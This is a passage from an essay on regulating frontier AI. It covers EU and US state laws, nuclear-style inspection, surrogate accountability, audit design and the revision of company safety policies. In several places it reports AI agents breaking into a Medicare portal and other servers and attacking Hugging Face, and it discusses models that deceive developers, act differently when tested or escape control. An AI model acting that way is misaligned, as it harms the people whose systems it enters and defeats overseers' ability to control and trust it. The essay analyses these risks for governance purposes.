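- assess and mitigate systemic risks "at Union level";
- report serious incidents to the authorities without undue delay;
- protect the model and the computers it runs on against theft and attack.

The duty to mitigate risks requires more than disclosure. A company that accurately described a serious danger but did nothing about it would be in breach. The article does not specify how much risk may remain.

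Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or appoint experts to do so, and require the company to reduce a risk. It can also restrict a model or take it off the European market, and fine the company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers come fairly close to the nuclear inspector's power to shut down a plant. But there is no hold point, because a developer does not need the Commission's consent before releasing a model.

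The Act mainly protects people in the European Union. An agent that entered a hospital's network in Lyon could lead to an investigation there. People insured by Medicare would benefit only if the measures a developer took to protect Europeans also protected them.

### Three American states

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027, and the governor of Illinois signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. All three laws follow the same template, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Their main duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue that train a model using more than 10²⁶ calculations. These developers must each publish and follow a safety framework, which is the developer's own plan for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks. The reporting times below come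 from Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026).

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time allowed for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Yearly independent audit | No | No | From 2028 |
| Maximum fine for a first violation | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| Maximum fine for a later violation | $1 million | $3 million | $3 million |

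The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires the framework from 2028. The developer must describe how it decides that a model's abilities have become dangerous, how it responds, and how it manages models used only inside the company. But it chooses the danger thresholds itself, and nobody has to approve them. It may also change the framework as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days, whereas a nuclear operator needs permission before relaxing an approved limit.

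Audits are the main innovation in Illinois. Advocates had wanted them in the earlier laws too, but they were dropped, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*. The auditor may see unredacted documents, must have no financial interest in the developer, and cannot be paid a fee that depends on the result. It reports on whether the developer has substantially complied with the Act and how well the developer's internal controls work, and the developer must publish the report with redactions. The law firm Cooley (2026) sees this as a move from making companies document their safety processes to making them show that the processes work as intended.

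However, the auditor does not have to decide whether the model is safe. The Act does not require companies "to prove their most powerful systems are safe" before release, although PYMNTS's *Illinois Governor Signs AI Safety Regulation Requiring Yearly LLM Audits* said it did. A developer could set a very high danger threshold, follow its framework exactly and pass the audit.

A discussion draft in Congress would have the federal government license organisations to audit the largest developers (DLA Piper, 2026). Virginia has asked its officials to study a similar idea.

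### Whom the state laws protect

Illinois defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model that helps with weapons such as biological ones, carries out a cyberattack or similar crime unsupervised, or escapes its developer's or user's control. The victims can live anywhere, including outside the United States. An accident that killed 40 people would not meet the definition, but a developer that had lost control of the model would still have to report it.

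Victims cannot enforce these duties. Wilson Sonsini, a law firm, notes that New York and Illinois expressly rule out private lawsuits under their Acts. In all three states, only the attorney general can seek the fines. California also lets certain employees sue if their company punishes them for reporting a danger. The Illinois Act does not affect other legal rights, so an injured person could still bring an ordinary negligence claim.

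The Medicare breach would probably not have been reportable under the Illinois Act. Nobody was known to have died or been physically injured, and the damage was far below $1 billion. An intrusion without such harm counts only if the model deceived its developer to get round the developer's controls, in a way that showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe. If OpenAI had reported the breach to Illinois anyway, the public would have had no right to see the report, and the Act lists only American recipients with whom officials may share it. A developer must also warn a suitable authority within 24 hours if it discovers an imminent danger of death or serious injury, but Australia could not have counted on that rule to learn of the breach at Services Australia.

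### Disclosure and reasonable care

In September 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest AI models to take reasonable care to prevent their models from posing an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage. Developers could not have released a model that posed such a risk, and would have needed to be able to shut down any model under their control. The attorney general could have sued developers who broke these rules. Newsom objected that the bill singled out the largest models whether or not anyone used them in risky settings, and that it could give the public a false sense of security.

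The developer in the earlier example could spend $40 million a year to halve a 1-in-100 yearly chance of doing $50 billion of harm. If it decides not to, its framework allows that choice, and it publishes an honest summary, it may have done all that the state laws require. Under SB 1047, the attorney general could have argued that reasonable care required the precaution, since it would prevent far more harm on average than it cost.

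New York's law changed in a similar way. The version of the RAISE Act that the legislature passed in 2025 would have barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The amended Act is instead modeled on California's law.

Disclosure is arguably the more realistic duty, because a small state agency can check whether a report has arrived but may not be able to tell whether a model poses an unreasonable risk. Employees, journalists and courts can also hold a company to its published framework. Kierans and colleagues point out that American courts judge carelessness by what is reasonable, not just by what is common. In 1932 a court faulted the owners of tugboats that had no working radio receivers, even though most tugs lacked them. An injured person might likewise use one developer's published precautions to show that another had been careless.

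But disclosure works only if someone can act on it. In a separate bill in the Illinois General Assembly, the sponsors sought more transparency but acknowledged in the findings that safety "will depend in part on frontier developers taking due care".

The fines are also small. A developer that promised the $40 million precaution in its framework and then didn't take it would risk a fine of $1 million for a first violation. It could avoid the fine by never making the promise, so these laws may encourage vague frameworks. Bad publicity might deter a company that cares about its reputation, but a duty of reasonable care has an advantage over these laws because a company cannot weaken it by rewriting its plan.

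Critics of SB 1047 could object that nobody knows what reasonable care with such models is, which is a serious difficulty for a company trying to obey the law. But courts already have to decide this in negligence cases after an injury, and the bill would have let the attorney general raise the question earlier.

### How far AI resembles nuclear power

Nuclear regulators can measure the hazard they oversee. They know roughly how much radioactive material a reactor contains and can detect very small amounts outside it. Engineers have recorded for decades how often pumps and valves fail, and plant owners learn what to repair from accidents at similar plants.

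There is no comparable unit for the danger of an AI model. The European and American laws rely on the amount of computation used in training, which only roughly indicates what a model can do. The European Commission may also classify a model by its abilities, but Kierans and colleagues find it unclear what would lead it to do so, apart from a few criteria such as the number of business users.

An alternative is to test the model itself, but specialists dispute what the tests show. A model that fails a task may lack the ability, or the testers may have prompted it poorly. A model may also behave differently when it is being watched. The Illinois Act allows for this possibility by treating some deception of the developer as a reportable incident. Ordinary software can also be designed to cheat a test. Volkswagen programmed diesel cars to run more cleanly during emissions tests, but engineers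 had written that code and investigators could find it. AI developers train their models instead of writing each behaviour, so they may not know that a model behaves differently during tests.

AI also changes faster than a power reactor, which may run for 60 years or more, so the reactor's regulator can spend years on its safety case. An AI developer may train a more capable model within months, or give an existing one new tools. A correct assessment of OpenAI's model without internet access, for example, might still have missed the danger to the Medicare portal.

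Hold points are also harder to place for AI. A reactor cannot melt down before its fuel is loaded, which happens on a known date. An AI system can do harm while its developer is still testing it or using it internally, so a check just before public release may come too late. The Illinois Act partly addresses this by requiring large developers to send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months.

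These differences make it harder to write a convincing safety case for an AI model, and Kierans and colleagues accept that the sources and likelihood of AI catastrophes are less clear than those of nuclear accidents. They still think developers can adapt the method. By describing what would have to go wrong and what is supposed to prevent it, developers can discover a missing precaution even if nobody can quantify the risk.

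Defenders of AI regulation can add that governments also regulated other industries before they had good measurements. The United States began inspecting steamboat boilers in 1838, while engineers still disagreed about why boilers exploded. According to TÜV UK (2022), an inspection company, engineers built many of Britain's early nuclear reactors before anyone needed a licence, and the first inspectors' principles for assessing safety were "in their infancy". Some government reactors remained outside the licensing system until the 1980s.

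The history supports starting early, but it also shows that early rules can be weak. The 1838 law gave boiler inspectors no clear standard, and explosions continued until Congress passed a stricter law in 1852. Parliament passed its first nuclear licensing law in 1959, two years after a fire at the Windscale reactor contaminated milk across about 500 square kilometres of farmland. Regulators in both industries learned partly from accidents, but the worst AI accidents might not leave enough people alive to write better rules.

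Much of the nuclear system does not depend on exact measurement. A regulator can require AI developers to keep records, report intrusions, admit inspectors and stop a system when ordered to, even if nobody agrees on how to test it. Agreement on tests matters more when a developer asks for consent to proceed. A nuclear applicant has to make the case for safety, and if it can't, the regulator refuses consent. AI developers may object that under this rule nobody could build an advanced model. For a model with wide access to other people's computers, being unable to make the case for safety might be a reason to wait. The objection is weaker against a narrower rule, such as one requiring OpenAI to keep an agent without the usual safeguards off the open internet until it had explained to an inspector what would stop the agent from breaking into other people's servers.

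## Who can enforce on behalf of those affected

An inspector who shuts down a reactor protects people who could not shut it down themselves. The American political theorist Jennifer Rubenstein calls this kind of enforcement surrogate accountability. In *Accountability in an Unequal World* (2007), she recommends it as a second-best solution where the people wronged are too weak to punish the wrongdoer. The villagers near the border plant and the people insured by Medicare are in that position.

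### Acting for people who cannot

*Democratic Accountability in a 'Demos' Less Global Space* (Dania, 2021) explains how inequality hinders setting standards, gathering information and imposing sanctions. A factory worker who is very poor and easy to replace cannot bargain over safety rules and probably won't complain when her employer breaks them. The employer keeps the records and has little reason to show them to someone who cannot punish it. The villagers would have this problem even if they were rich and well educated, because no government that answers to them controls the plant's licence.

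A surrogate can take over any part of this work. A campaign group might negotiate safety rules for the factory, a journalist might find out whether the owner follows them, and a large customer might stop buying if he doesn't. The sanction has to be about the right size, because a company will treat a small fine as a business cost, while the threat of a ruinous one may stop it taking any risks at all.

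Rubenstein usually ranks surrogate accountability below the ordinary kind, partly because the people it is meant to help have no power over the surrogate. In one of her examples, campaign groups sanction the World Bank for failing to protect Chinese peasants affected by its projects, but the peasants did not appoint those groups and cannot sanction them.

A surrogate may also enforce a standard that the person it is protecting rejects. Dovi's *Accountability as Resistance* quotes Rubenstein's example of refugee women in West Africa who had sex with aid workers in exchange for food. Some of the women did not want the agencies to punish the men. One told investigators that if she named the man he would be fired, and asked how she would then feed her child and herself. Rubenstein says that firing him could not easily be called accountability to her. The agency might still be right to fire him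 in order to protect other women, but it would then owe her another way of getting food.

The political scientist Mathias Koenig-Archibugi objects, in a passage Dania quotes, that people are always claiming to act for others and that it is hard to tell which claims are valid. A man who says he speaks for the villagers may be their elected spokesman or may have appointed himself. Such cases are hard to classify, but one can still ask how well he serves the villagers.

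### Seven mechanisms

Grant and Keohane list seven ways of holding power to account in world politics, and give an example of each.

| Mechanism | Who imposes the cost | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical | Leaders of an organisation | The UN Secretary-General's authority over officials |
| Supervisory | States | Control of the World Bank by its executive board |
| Fiscal | Funders | Governments that withhold their UN dues |
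| Legal | Courts | The International Criminal Court |
| Market | Investors and consumers | Lenders that refuse to finance poor countries' governments in a financial crisis |
| Peer | Similar organisations | A marine certification body's check on a dispute between Greenpeace and Shell |
| Public reputation | Peers and the general public | The influence the United States loses by acting alone |

A surrogate can use any of these mechanisms. In 2020 the mining company Rio Tinto destroyed ancient rock shelters in Australia that were sacred to the local Aboriginal people. As Dania notes, investors demanded action, and within four months the chief executive had agreed to leave. The investors used market accountability, a power the Aboriginal owners lacked, but too late to save the shelters.

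Grant and Keohane point out that anyone who wants to hold the powerful to account needs power too. They also consider the existing accountability mechanisms haphazard, because nothing ensures that the worst abuses get the most attention. Pressure can even do harm. They thought the World Bank, after years of criticism for building big dams, would probably avoid building more, including some that would help poor countries.

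### What to ask of a surrogate

Rubenstein judges surrogates by how closely their actions match what the affected people would have done themselves. She asks whether a surrogate gathered the information those people would have wanted and imposed the sanctions they would have imposed. A surrogate may fall short because it knows too little, has no power to punish, or depends on the controller for money. If the people it acts for cannot question or replace it, it may also have no reason to listen to them.

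The border plant's inspector has considerable knowledge and power, since she can read the operator's records and close the plant. She is fairly independent of the operator, unless ministers badly need electricity. But she answers to a government the villagers do not elect.

An American state's attorney general, its chief legal officer, can take a company to court and does not depend on it for money. Attorneys general usually know less about a technology than specialist inspectors do, and may investigate only after someone complains. Voters elect them in most states, so they have reason to listen to those voters but little reason to listen to people abroad.

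Auditors can learn a great deal if the company gives them access to its files, but they can only report what they find, and somebody else has to act on it. Their independence depends largely on who chooses and pays them.

An insurer has good reason to inspect a plant it insures because its own money is at risk, and it can raise the premium or refuse cover. But it has a financial incentive to prevent only the harm it might have to pay for. If the law caps the operator's liability, or nearby villagers have no practical way to sue, the insurer has little reason to ask for a second cooling system to protect them.

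Campaign groups are usually independent of the companies they criticise, but may know much less about them. In 1995 Greenpeace campaigned against Shell's plan to dump the Brent Spar oil installation in the North Sea, saying it contained 5,000 tons of oil. The campaign badly damaged Shell's reputation before Greenpeace admitted its figure was far too high. Grant and Keohane say few such groups have clear procedures for answering to anyone except their members and donors.

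A campaign's mistakes may harm the people it is meant to help. A 2010 American law required companies to show that minerals in their products had not helped fund the war in the Democratic Republic of Congo. Two campaign groups, the Enough Project and Global Witness, helped write that part of the law. Critics warned that mining companies would leave and that tens of thousands of miners would lose their jobs. In *The Misuse of Power, Not Bad Representation* (2014), Rubenstein writes that this seems largely to have happened, though Enough disagrees. Congolese organisations estimated that the law had hurt between five and twelve million people, counting the miners' dependants.

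Rubenstein would judge such groups on whether they misuse their power, which she sees as rather like a government's. She does not think it helps much to call them bad representatives of the miners, since most of them deny representing anyone. She thinks Oxfam did better in Ghana, where it worked with three local organisations on a report criticising the national health insurance scheme. The scheme's managers attacked the report but later changed how they counted the people covered.

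Journalists can be good at finding things out, but they depend on others to impose sanctions. In 1997 campaigners and an American television programme exposed conditions in Nicaraguan clothing factories, and Dania reports that companies including Nike and Reebok then admitted some responsibility. Such attention may not last or produce what the workers want. *Accountability-by-proxy in transnational non-state governance* (2012), an article on labour-rights schemes in which consumers and activists act for workers, notes that the intended beneficiaries do not always seem to welcome the results.

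In the Medicare case, an inspector or auditor with access to OpenAI's records would have had the best chance of finding the breach.

### Auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996, many of the factories most likely to pollute in the Indian state of Gujarat have had to hire private auditors, who measure pollution three times a year and report to the state regulator. An audit firm could work for the same factory for no more than three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off auditors who filed false reports. But factories chose their own auditors and paid them an average of about 24,000 rupees. A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind, cost roughly 40,000, so some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

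In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) describe a two-year experiment that they ran with the regulator at 473 plants. They chose about half the plants at random and changed the rules for them:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- They paid the auditors from a central fund, at a flat rate of 45,000 rupees that covered the cost of the work.
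- Independent engineers repeated a random fifth of the auditors' readings, without warning the plants.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings had been close to the engineers' readings.

To calculate the bonus, the researchers divided the difference between the two readings for each pollutant by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the engineers' readings varied, and averaged the results. The more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

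Under the old rules, 29 per cent of the auditors' readings falsely showed a plant to be within the legal limit, often just below it. The new rules cut such false reports by about 80 per cent. Audit firms that worked under both sets of rules at the same time reported more truthfully under the new ones, so the improvement did not come simply from using more honest firms.

The plants also cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, with most of the reduction at the dirtiest plants. Accurate reports put these plants most at risk, because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties, such as cutting off the electricity, for plants that were far over the limit.

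The plants received the changes as a package, so the experiment cannot show how much each one contributed. Duflo and colleagues think the changes supported one another. Repeat readings would have achieved less if plants could still have hired the most lenient auditor, as would random assignment if the fee had been too low to pay for the measurements.

Meanwhile, the same four economists tested whether more inspections would help, and reported the results in *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018). They doubled the inspection rate at some plants, assigning the extra visits at random, but those plants complied only slightly better. Officials normally sent inspectors where they expected to find serious pollution, and these visits found more of the worst offenders than the random ones did. Using a statistical model, the economists estimated that inspections chosen by officials cut pollution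 about three times as much as the same number chosen at random.

Randomly assigning auditors helped because it stopped factories from picking lenient ones. Randomly choosing which factories to inspect helped much less, because it sent inspectors to many that were fairly clean.

### Applying this to AI audits

AI developers often choose and pay the outsiders who test their models, as the factories did. *Outsider Oversight* (2022) says there are significant benefits to letting a regulator choose the auditors or paying them from a central fund. It warns that auditors hired by technology companies may be bound by secrecy agreements or compete for the companies' other business. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) recommends public registers of conflicts of interest, limits on other work for the client, and a waiting period before an auditor takes a job with a company it has audited. It suggests that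 publishing the terms may improve audits where clients pay auditors directly. These rules seem sensible, but Gujarat's safeguards did little good while the factories chose and paid their auditors.

In one way, repeat checks would be easier for AI than for factories. A factory's smoke changes from day to day, so two honest auditors may get different readings. A developer can keep an exact copy of a model, and a second team can run the same tests on it. But if the two teams' results agree, this shows only that the first team reported its results honestly. Gujarat had legal limits for each pollutant, whereas specialists still dispute what tests of an AI model reveal about its danger.

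Someone must also be willing to act on an accurate report. Factories in Gujarat had reason to clean up because the regulator punished them fairly often. In the year before the experiment, it had cut off the utilities of about a tenth of the plants in the study that filed audits. Better auditors in Illinois would find more violations, but the fines there are so small that a large developer might prefer to pay them rather than comply.

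### The attorneys general's terms

The attorneys general of Delaware and California had a say in OpenAI's 2025 reorganisation because they enforce the duties of non-profits, and OpenAI's parent was a non-profit. The Delaware attorney general set out terms in a statement of no objection that October. Those terms went further than the promise that directors would consider only the mission on questions of safety.

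Under these terms, the non-profit foundation appoints the company's directors and can remove them. A safety committee of the foundation's board can demand precautions and stop the release of a model, even if the company's own risk limits would allow it. The committee's chair may attend the company's board meetings but may not be a director of the company. The company must notify the attorney general before making major changes to its governance.

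This gives the committee considerable knowledge and power, but it is less independent. The foundation's board can replace the committee's members, and the terms required only two foundation directors, including the committee's chair, to stay off the company's board. The power to stop a release would not have kept the agent out of the Medicare portal, because OpenAI was using the agent internally. But the committee can also review how the company develops its models, and it could have demanded better safeguards in that process.

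Voters in the two states can dismiss the attorneys general, and Delaware has only about a million inhabitants. OpenAI's mission is to benefit all of humanity, so the attorneys general should consider an Australian pensioner's safety when they decide whether the company has kept to that mission. But she cannot vote in either state, and none of the terms requires anyone to ask for her views. The mission also covers people not yet born, but nobody has the job of representing them.

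### Private auditors in California

In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025) proposes that governments authorise private bodies to check AI developers. Joining would be voluntary, and developers that met a heightened standard of care would be protected from lawsuits over harm their customers did with their models. Ball wants several private bodies to compete because he thinks a single government regulator would adapt too slowly. They would check the whole company, including models it uses only internally.

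Two California measures of 2026, SB 813 and AB 1405, also rely on private auditors. Under an early draft of SB 813, the attorney general would approve the auditors and could withdraw that approval. A certificate from an approved auditor would help a developer defend itself against injury claims. The 2025 text of AB 1405 required AI auditors to enrol with a state agency and allowed the public to report misconduct.

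Competition is the weak point of such schemes. Gujarat's factories also chose among approved auditors, and the auditors who won business charged too little to measure pollution properly. Ball's scheme includes safeguards against private bodies competing by lowering their standards, and the threat of losing state approval should make them more careful. Gujarat's regulator could also withdraw auditors' approval, but without repeat readings it had little evidence of who was cheating. California could assign auditors at random and repeat some of their tests, though this would remove much of the competition that Ball hopes for.

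Under the early draft, the state could dismiss a private body. Developers who may choose their auditor can in effect dismiss it too, by moving to a more lenient one. The people at risk could not remove an auditor in either way, though a right to report misconduct would give them some influence if they knew enough to use it. Ball's scheme might also prevent a person defrauded by a customer using a certified model from suing its developer. It would not have affected any claim over the Medicare breach, because no customer was using the agent. Foreigners and future people would benefit from careful checks but would have no say in who carried them out.

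### Evaluators inside the companies

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, in which he committed the company to embedding third-party evaluators within it. Altman pledged that OpenAI would match this commitment, according to the news agency ANI. An evaluator who works inside a company could learn much more than an auditor who visits once a year, and might have found the Medicare intrusion before OpenAI's security team did.

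How much this helps outsiders depends on whom the evaluators may tell. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) warns that auditors may have to keep quiet about shortcomings they find, or may get too little cooperation from a company's staff. It recommends early testing by external testers whom the developer has not selected. If an evaluator had learned of the Medicare breach in August and could report it only to OpenAI, her report would have gone only to the one party that already knew about the breach.

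A company that invites evaluators in can normally ask them to leave. Bad publicity might deter it, but the people at risk could not stop it. The Australian committee's proposal is stronger in this respect, because it would make independent experts a condition of training models in Australia. The government could enforce that condition, and Australians could vote the government out if it didn't. People in Indonesia, who have no vote there, would still depend on Australia to look after their interests.

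Future people cannot vote, so someone alive now has to choose who represents them. A 2015 law in Wales created a Future Generations Commissioner, who can review the work of public bodies, which must follow the resulting recommendations unless they have a good reason not to. A similar official could examine plans for burying reactor waste, or ask an AI developer how its decisions might affect people a century from now. Welsh ministers appoint the commissioner, who might be tempted to please them, but the commissioner serves a single seven-year term and so does not depend on them for reappointment.

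## Safety duties that a controller imposes on itself

AI companies have made many safety promises that no law required. Both Anthropic and OpenAI, for example, have agreed to admit outside evaluators, and each has published a policy on how to handle dangerous models. But a company that writes its own rules can usually change them, and Thomas Hobbes thought such rules do not bind their maker at all.

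### Hobbes's argument

In *Of Civil Laws*, chapter 26 of *Leviathan*, Hobbes denied that a sovereign has to obey its own laws. His argument is general enough to cover a company:

1. Whoever can impose an obligation can also cancel it.
2. So someone who puts only himself under an obligation can cancel it whenever he likes.
3. Someone who can be free whenever he likes is free already.
4. So someone who puts only himself under an obligation is not really under one.

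Suppose the operator of the border plant makes a rule never to run the reactor with a broken pump. On Hobbes's view, the rule gives the villagers nothing, because a manager who wants to run the reactor can cancel the rule first.

The American philosopher Marcus Singer argued similarly in 1959 that nobody has duties to himself. If you owe someone a duty, she has a right against you, and she can give up that right and release you. If you owed a duty to yourself, you could therefore release yourself from it, but Singer thought it essential to an obligation that the person bound by it can't do that.

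Muñoz, in *The Paradox of Duties to Oneself*, argues that people can release themselves from duties but are bound by them until they do. He takes the point from G. A. Cohen, who replied to Hobbes that a sovereign who can repeal a law is still subject to it until he repeals it. A student who can leave a class by signing a form still has to turn up until she signs it.

Muñoz tests Hobbes's third premise with the logic of permission. If ◊*p* means that *p* is permissible, the premise becomes

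◊◊*p* → ◊*p*,

or in words, whatever you may make permissible is permissible already. This is false in ordinary cases. You may ask your neighbour to lend you her bicycle, and if she agrees, you may ride it. It doesn't follow that you may ride it without asking.

If a plant's own rule forbids running the reactor with a broken pump, a manager who does so breaks the rule, even if the manager changes it afterwards. California's law on AI developers also distinguishes between breaking a rule and changing it. The law requires the largest developers to follow their published safety frameworks but lets them change those frameworks.

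Muñoz admits that a duty you can freely cancel may give you no reason to comply. If a sovereign who has banned littering wants to litter, the ban only gives him a reason to repeal it first. Paul Schofield compares someone with such a duty to a prisoner who holds the keys to her own handcuffs.

Schaab replies in *Binding Oneself* that releasing oneself from a duty is harder than this comparison suggests. In one example, from the philosopher Yuliya Kanygina, a medical student injects himself with an experimental drug out of bravado, while a leading scientist does so after carefully weighing the risk to her health against the possible discovery. Kanygina thinks only the scientist has released herself from the duty not to harm herself. A board that weakened a safety rule overnight because a rival had announced a new product would be more like the student.

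But even the scientist could release herself only because the health at risk was her own. The plant's directors cannot release themselves from a duty to the villagers by thinking carefully. Hobbes's argument therefore applies only to duties that a controller owes to nobody else. For those duties, it matters a great deal who can change the rules and how easily.

### Who can change the promises

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. In it, the company mainly promised to adopt stricter safeguards if a model became capable of something dangerous, such as helping to make biological weapons. In *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Long-Term Benefit Trust*, a post from that year, the company wrote that the policy implicitly required it to pause training if its models advanced faster than it could adopt those safeguards.

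Version 3.0, of 24 February 2026, dropped that pledge. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. In version 3.1, Anthropic (2026) clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks this appropriate. In Hohfeld's terms, Anthropic gave up the duty to pause but kept the liberty to do so.

Under the 2023 arrangements, Anthropic's board can change the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial stake in the company and choose some of its directors. Version 3.0 took effect on the day Anthropic announced it. By the end of May 2026, Anthropic had issued eight versions, four of them since that February.

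Some of the changes do look like Hobbes's sovereign repealing the laws that trouble him, because the company that had to meet the standard was the one that relaxed it. In 2024 Anthropic finished a round of tests three days after its three-month deadline, and then lengthened the interval to six months. It said the delay had produced better tests and that it wanted to avoid rushing them. In May 2025 it excluded sophisticated insiders from the threats that one of its security standards had to cover, the same month it first put the corresponding safeguards into use. Both changes may have been sensible, and Anthropic disclosed the missed deadline itself.

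The Trust's own powers are harder to change. According to Anthropic's 2023 account, a large enough majority of stockholders can alter them without the trustees' consent. This would require persuading many investors, but the people the Trust is meant to benefit would have no vote.

OpenAI's equivalent policy is its Preparedness Framework. Under the April 2025 version, an internal advisory group recommends changes, the company's leaders decide on them, and a board committee oversees the process. OpenAI may also relax its requirements if a rival releases a dangerous system without comparable safeguards, but it must say publicly that it has done so and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. In August 2026, Axios reported that OpenAI was going to rewrite its safety rules after its agents had attacked Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models.

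State laws such as California's add a little notice by requiring a developer to publish a changed framework within 30 days, but they may not cover every promise the developer has made. Anthropic (2026) says that the documents it uses to comply with such laws include a separate Frontier Compliance Framework, so breaching its Responsible Scaling Policy would not necessarily break the law.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is the easiest to abandon. President Trump signed it on 29 September 2026 with the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The companies agreed to have internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee on safety, according to the Associated Press and Forbes. Trump called the Accord "morally binding", but NDTV Profit reported that it has no legal force. A company could therefore stop following it without notice, though this would bring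 bad publicity and perhaps the president's displeasure.

### Promising someone else

Hobbes's argument does not apply to a promise made to another person, because only that person can cancel it. If you promise a friend that you will give up smoking, the duty concerns your own body, but you owe it to your friend. Likewise, if the plant's operator promised the village council a second cooling system, only the council could release the operator from that promise.

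AI companies have mostly avoided promises of this kind. Anthropic calls its policy a "voluntary framework". Version 3.0 of the policy requires the company to publish a plan for its safety work, but describes the plan's goals as public targets on which the company will grade itself, rather than "hard commitments".

A pledge to all of humanity has a different problem, which resembles an example that Muñoz takes from the philosopher Daniel Kading. Someone promises a friend to do something after the friend's death. Once the friend dies, he can no longer release the person who made the promise, so it still stands. Nobody can release a company on humanity's behalf either, so if OpenAI has promised humanity something in its Charter, being able to edit the document does not entitle it to cancel the promise. But humanity, like the dead friend, is in no position to complain if the promise is broken.

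How readily the other party would agree to a release also matters. Muñoz imagines promising a lift from the airport to someone who would happily find another way home if asked. He argues that this promise gives you a reason to phone and ask for a release, but no reason to drive there. Schaab disagrees, arguing that the duty lapses only if you actually ask and that a decent person would still feel bound by it.

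Even if Schaab is right, such a promise offers little protection to anyone else. On the day he signed the Accord, Trump vowed never to "stifle" AI, according to the Associated Press. If the companies made their promise to him, he would probably release them from it. They could instead make promises to people who are less likely to release them. For instance, OpenAI could sign a contract with the Australian government to report any intrusion within a day, and Australia could sue if OpenAI broke it.

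### Giving someone else the key

Kading also mentions promises in which the person entitled to cancel them gives that power to a third party. A controller could similarly give an outsider the final say over changes to its rules. It could then no longer free itself at will, an ability on which Hobbes's second premise depends.

The philosopher Baruch Spinoza thought that even kings could be bound by rules they had made. In a passage quoted in the second part of *Ulysses Unbound*, Jon Elster's book on self-binding, he pointed out that the ancient kings of Persia could not repeal their own laws. His source was the Book of Daniel, in which the king wants to spare Daniel from the lions but cannot, because of his own decree. The story also shows why somebody should be able to change the rules. If a reactor's operator discovers that a required test damages the pumps, for example, an inspector could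 be allowed to waive it.

If an inspector can overrule the plant's manager about a pump, she has more authority over the pump than the manager does, which is what the villagers would want. So although Hobbes would object that whoever has the final say is the real sovereign, the objection is weak when applied to a company.

Anthropic has given its Trust part of this role. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research institute GovAI, reports that both the board and the Trust must give their approval when Anthropic justifies going ahead with a model partly on its marginal risk, meaning the danger it adds to what other companies' models already pose. Since April 2026, the Trust has also been able to request an outside review of the company's risk reports and approve the reviewers.

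These powers are useful, but the 2023 arrangements gave the Trust only a right to be consulted on changes to the policy itself. A commenter on the 2023 post doubted that it would be a meaningful check in practice. This may have been too pessimistic, because a group that chooses directors has some influence over a board that ignores its advice. But the villagers would probably not trust a similar body at the plant if the operator's shareholders could change its powers.

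### Making it costly to withdraw

In the *Odyssey*, Ulysses has his sailors tie him to the mast so he can hear the Sirens without steering the ship towards them. Elster studied such precautions, known as precommitment, in *Ulysses Unbound* (2000). Its first chapter, *Ulysses Revisited*, describes several ways people protect themselves against passion or a change of mind. They may remove an option, make it more expensive, delay it, or avoid finding out that it exists.

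A developer could make it expensive to drop a certain safeguard by depositing $200 million with an independent trustee, who would give the money away if the developer did so. A developer that cared only about money would then keep the safeguard if it stood to gain $100 million by dropping it, but not if it stood to gain $1 billion. The deposit would have to exceed the possible gain, and an early lead in AI may be worth a great deal.

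Delaying changes to a safety policy requires fewer resources and might work better. If a company had to give six months' notice before weakening its policy, it could not weaken it to release a model next month, and outsiders would have time to object. The company should still be able to strengthen the policy at once.

At present the main damage is to a company's reputation. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy drew critical coverage, including an article in Transformer titled "The end of voluntary pauses". But later in 2026 Anthropic raised $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion, so the criticism does not seem to have deterred investors much.

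In *Ulysses Unbound*, a lecture that shares its title with Elster's book, the political economist Krzysztof Pelc (2026) asks his students how the sailors know which Ulysses to trust, the one who gave the order or the one who begs them to untie him. The sailors can tell easily, because Ulysses warned them that the song would affect his judgement. Anthropic's staff had a harder case in February 2026. The company said it had learned that its thresholds were far more ambiguous than it had expected, and that a model could come close to one without anyone being sure it had crossed it. That is a respectable reason to revise a policy. But Anthropic also faced much stronger competition than in 2023, and people under pressure can easily mistake a convenient conclusion for a lesson learned. This is a reason to give the decision to someone not under the same pressure.

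Elster came to doubt that politics offers many real cases of self-binding, influenced by the historian Jens Arup Seip, who had told him, "In politics, people never try to bind themselves, only to bind others." Elster found this too stark but close to the truth. Anthropic openly hoped that its policy would influence others, and says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar ones within months. Outsiders may gain more from a company's influence on other companies than from its attempts to bind itself, as long as the companies don't all loosen their policies together.

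### What companies have done without compulsion

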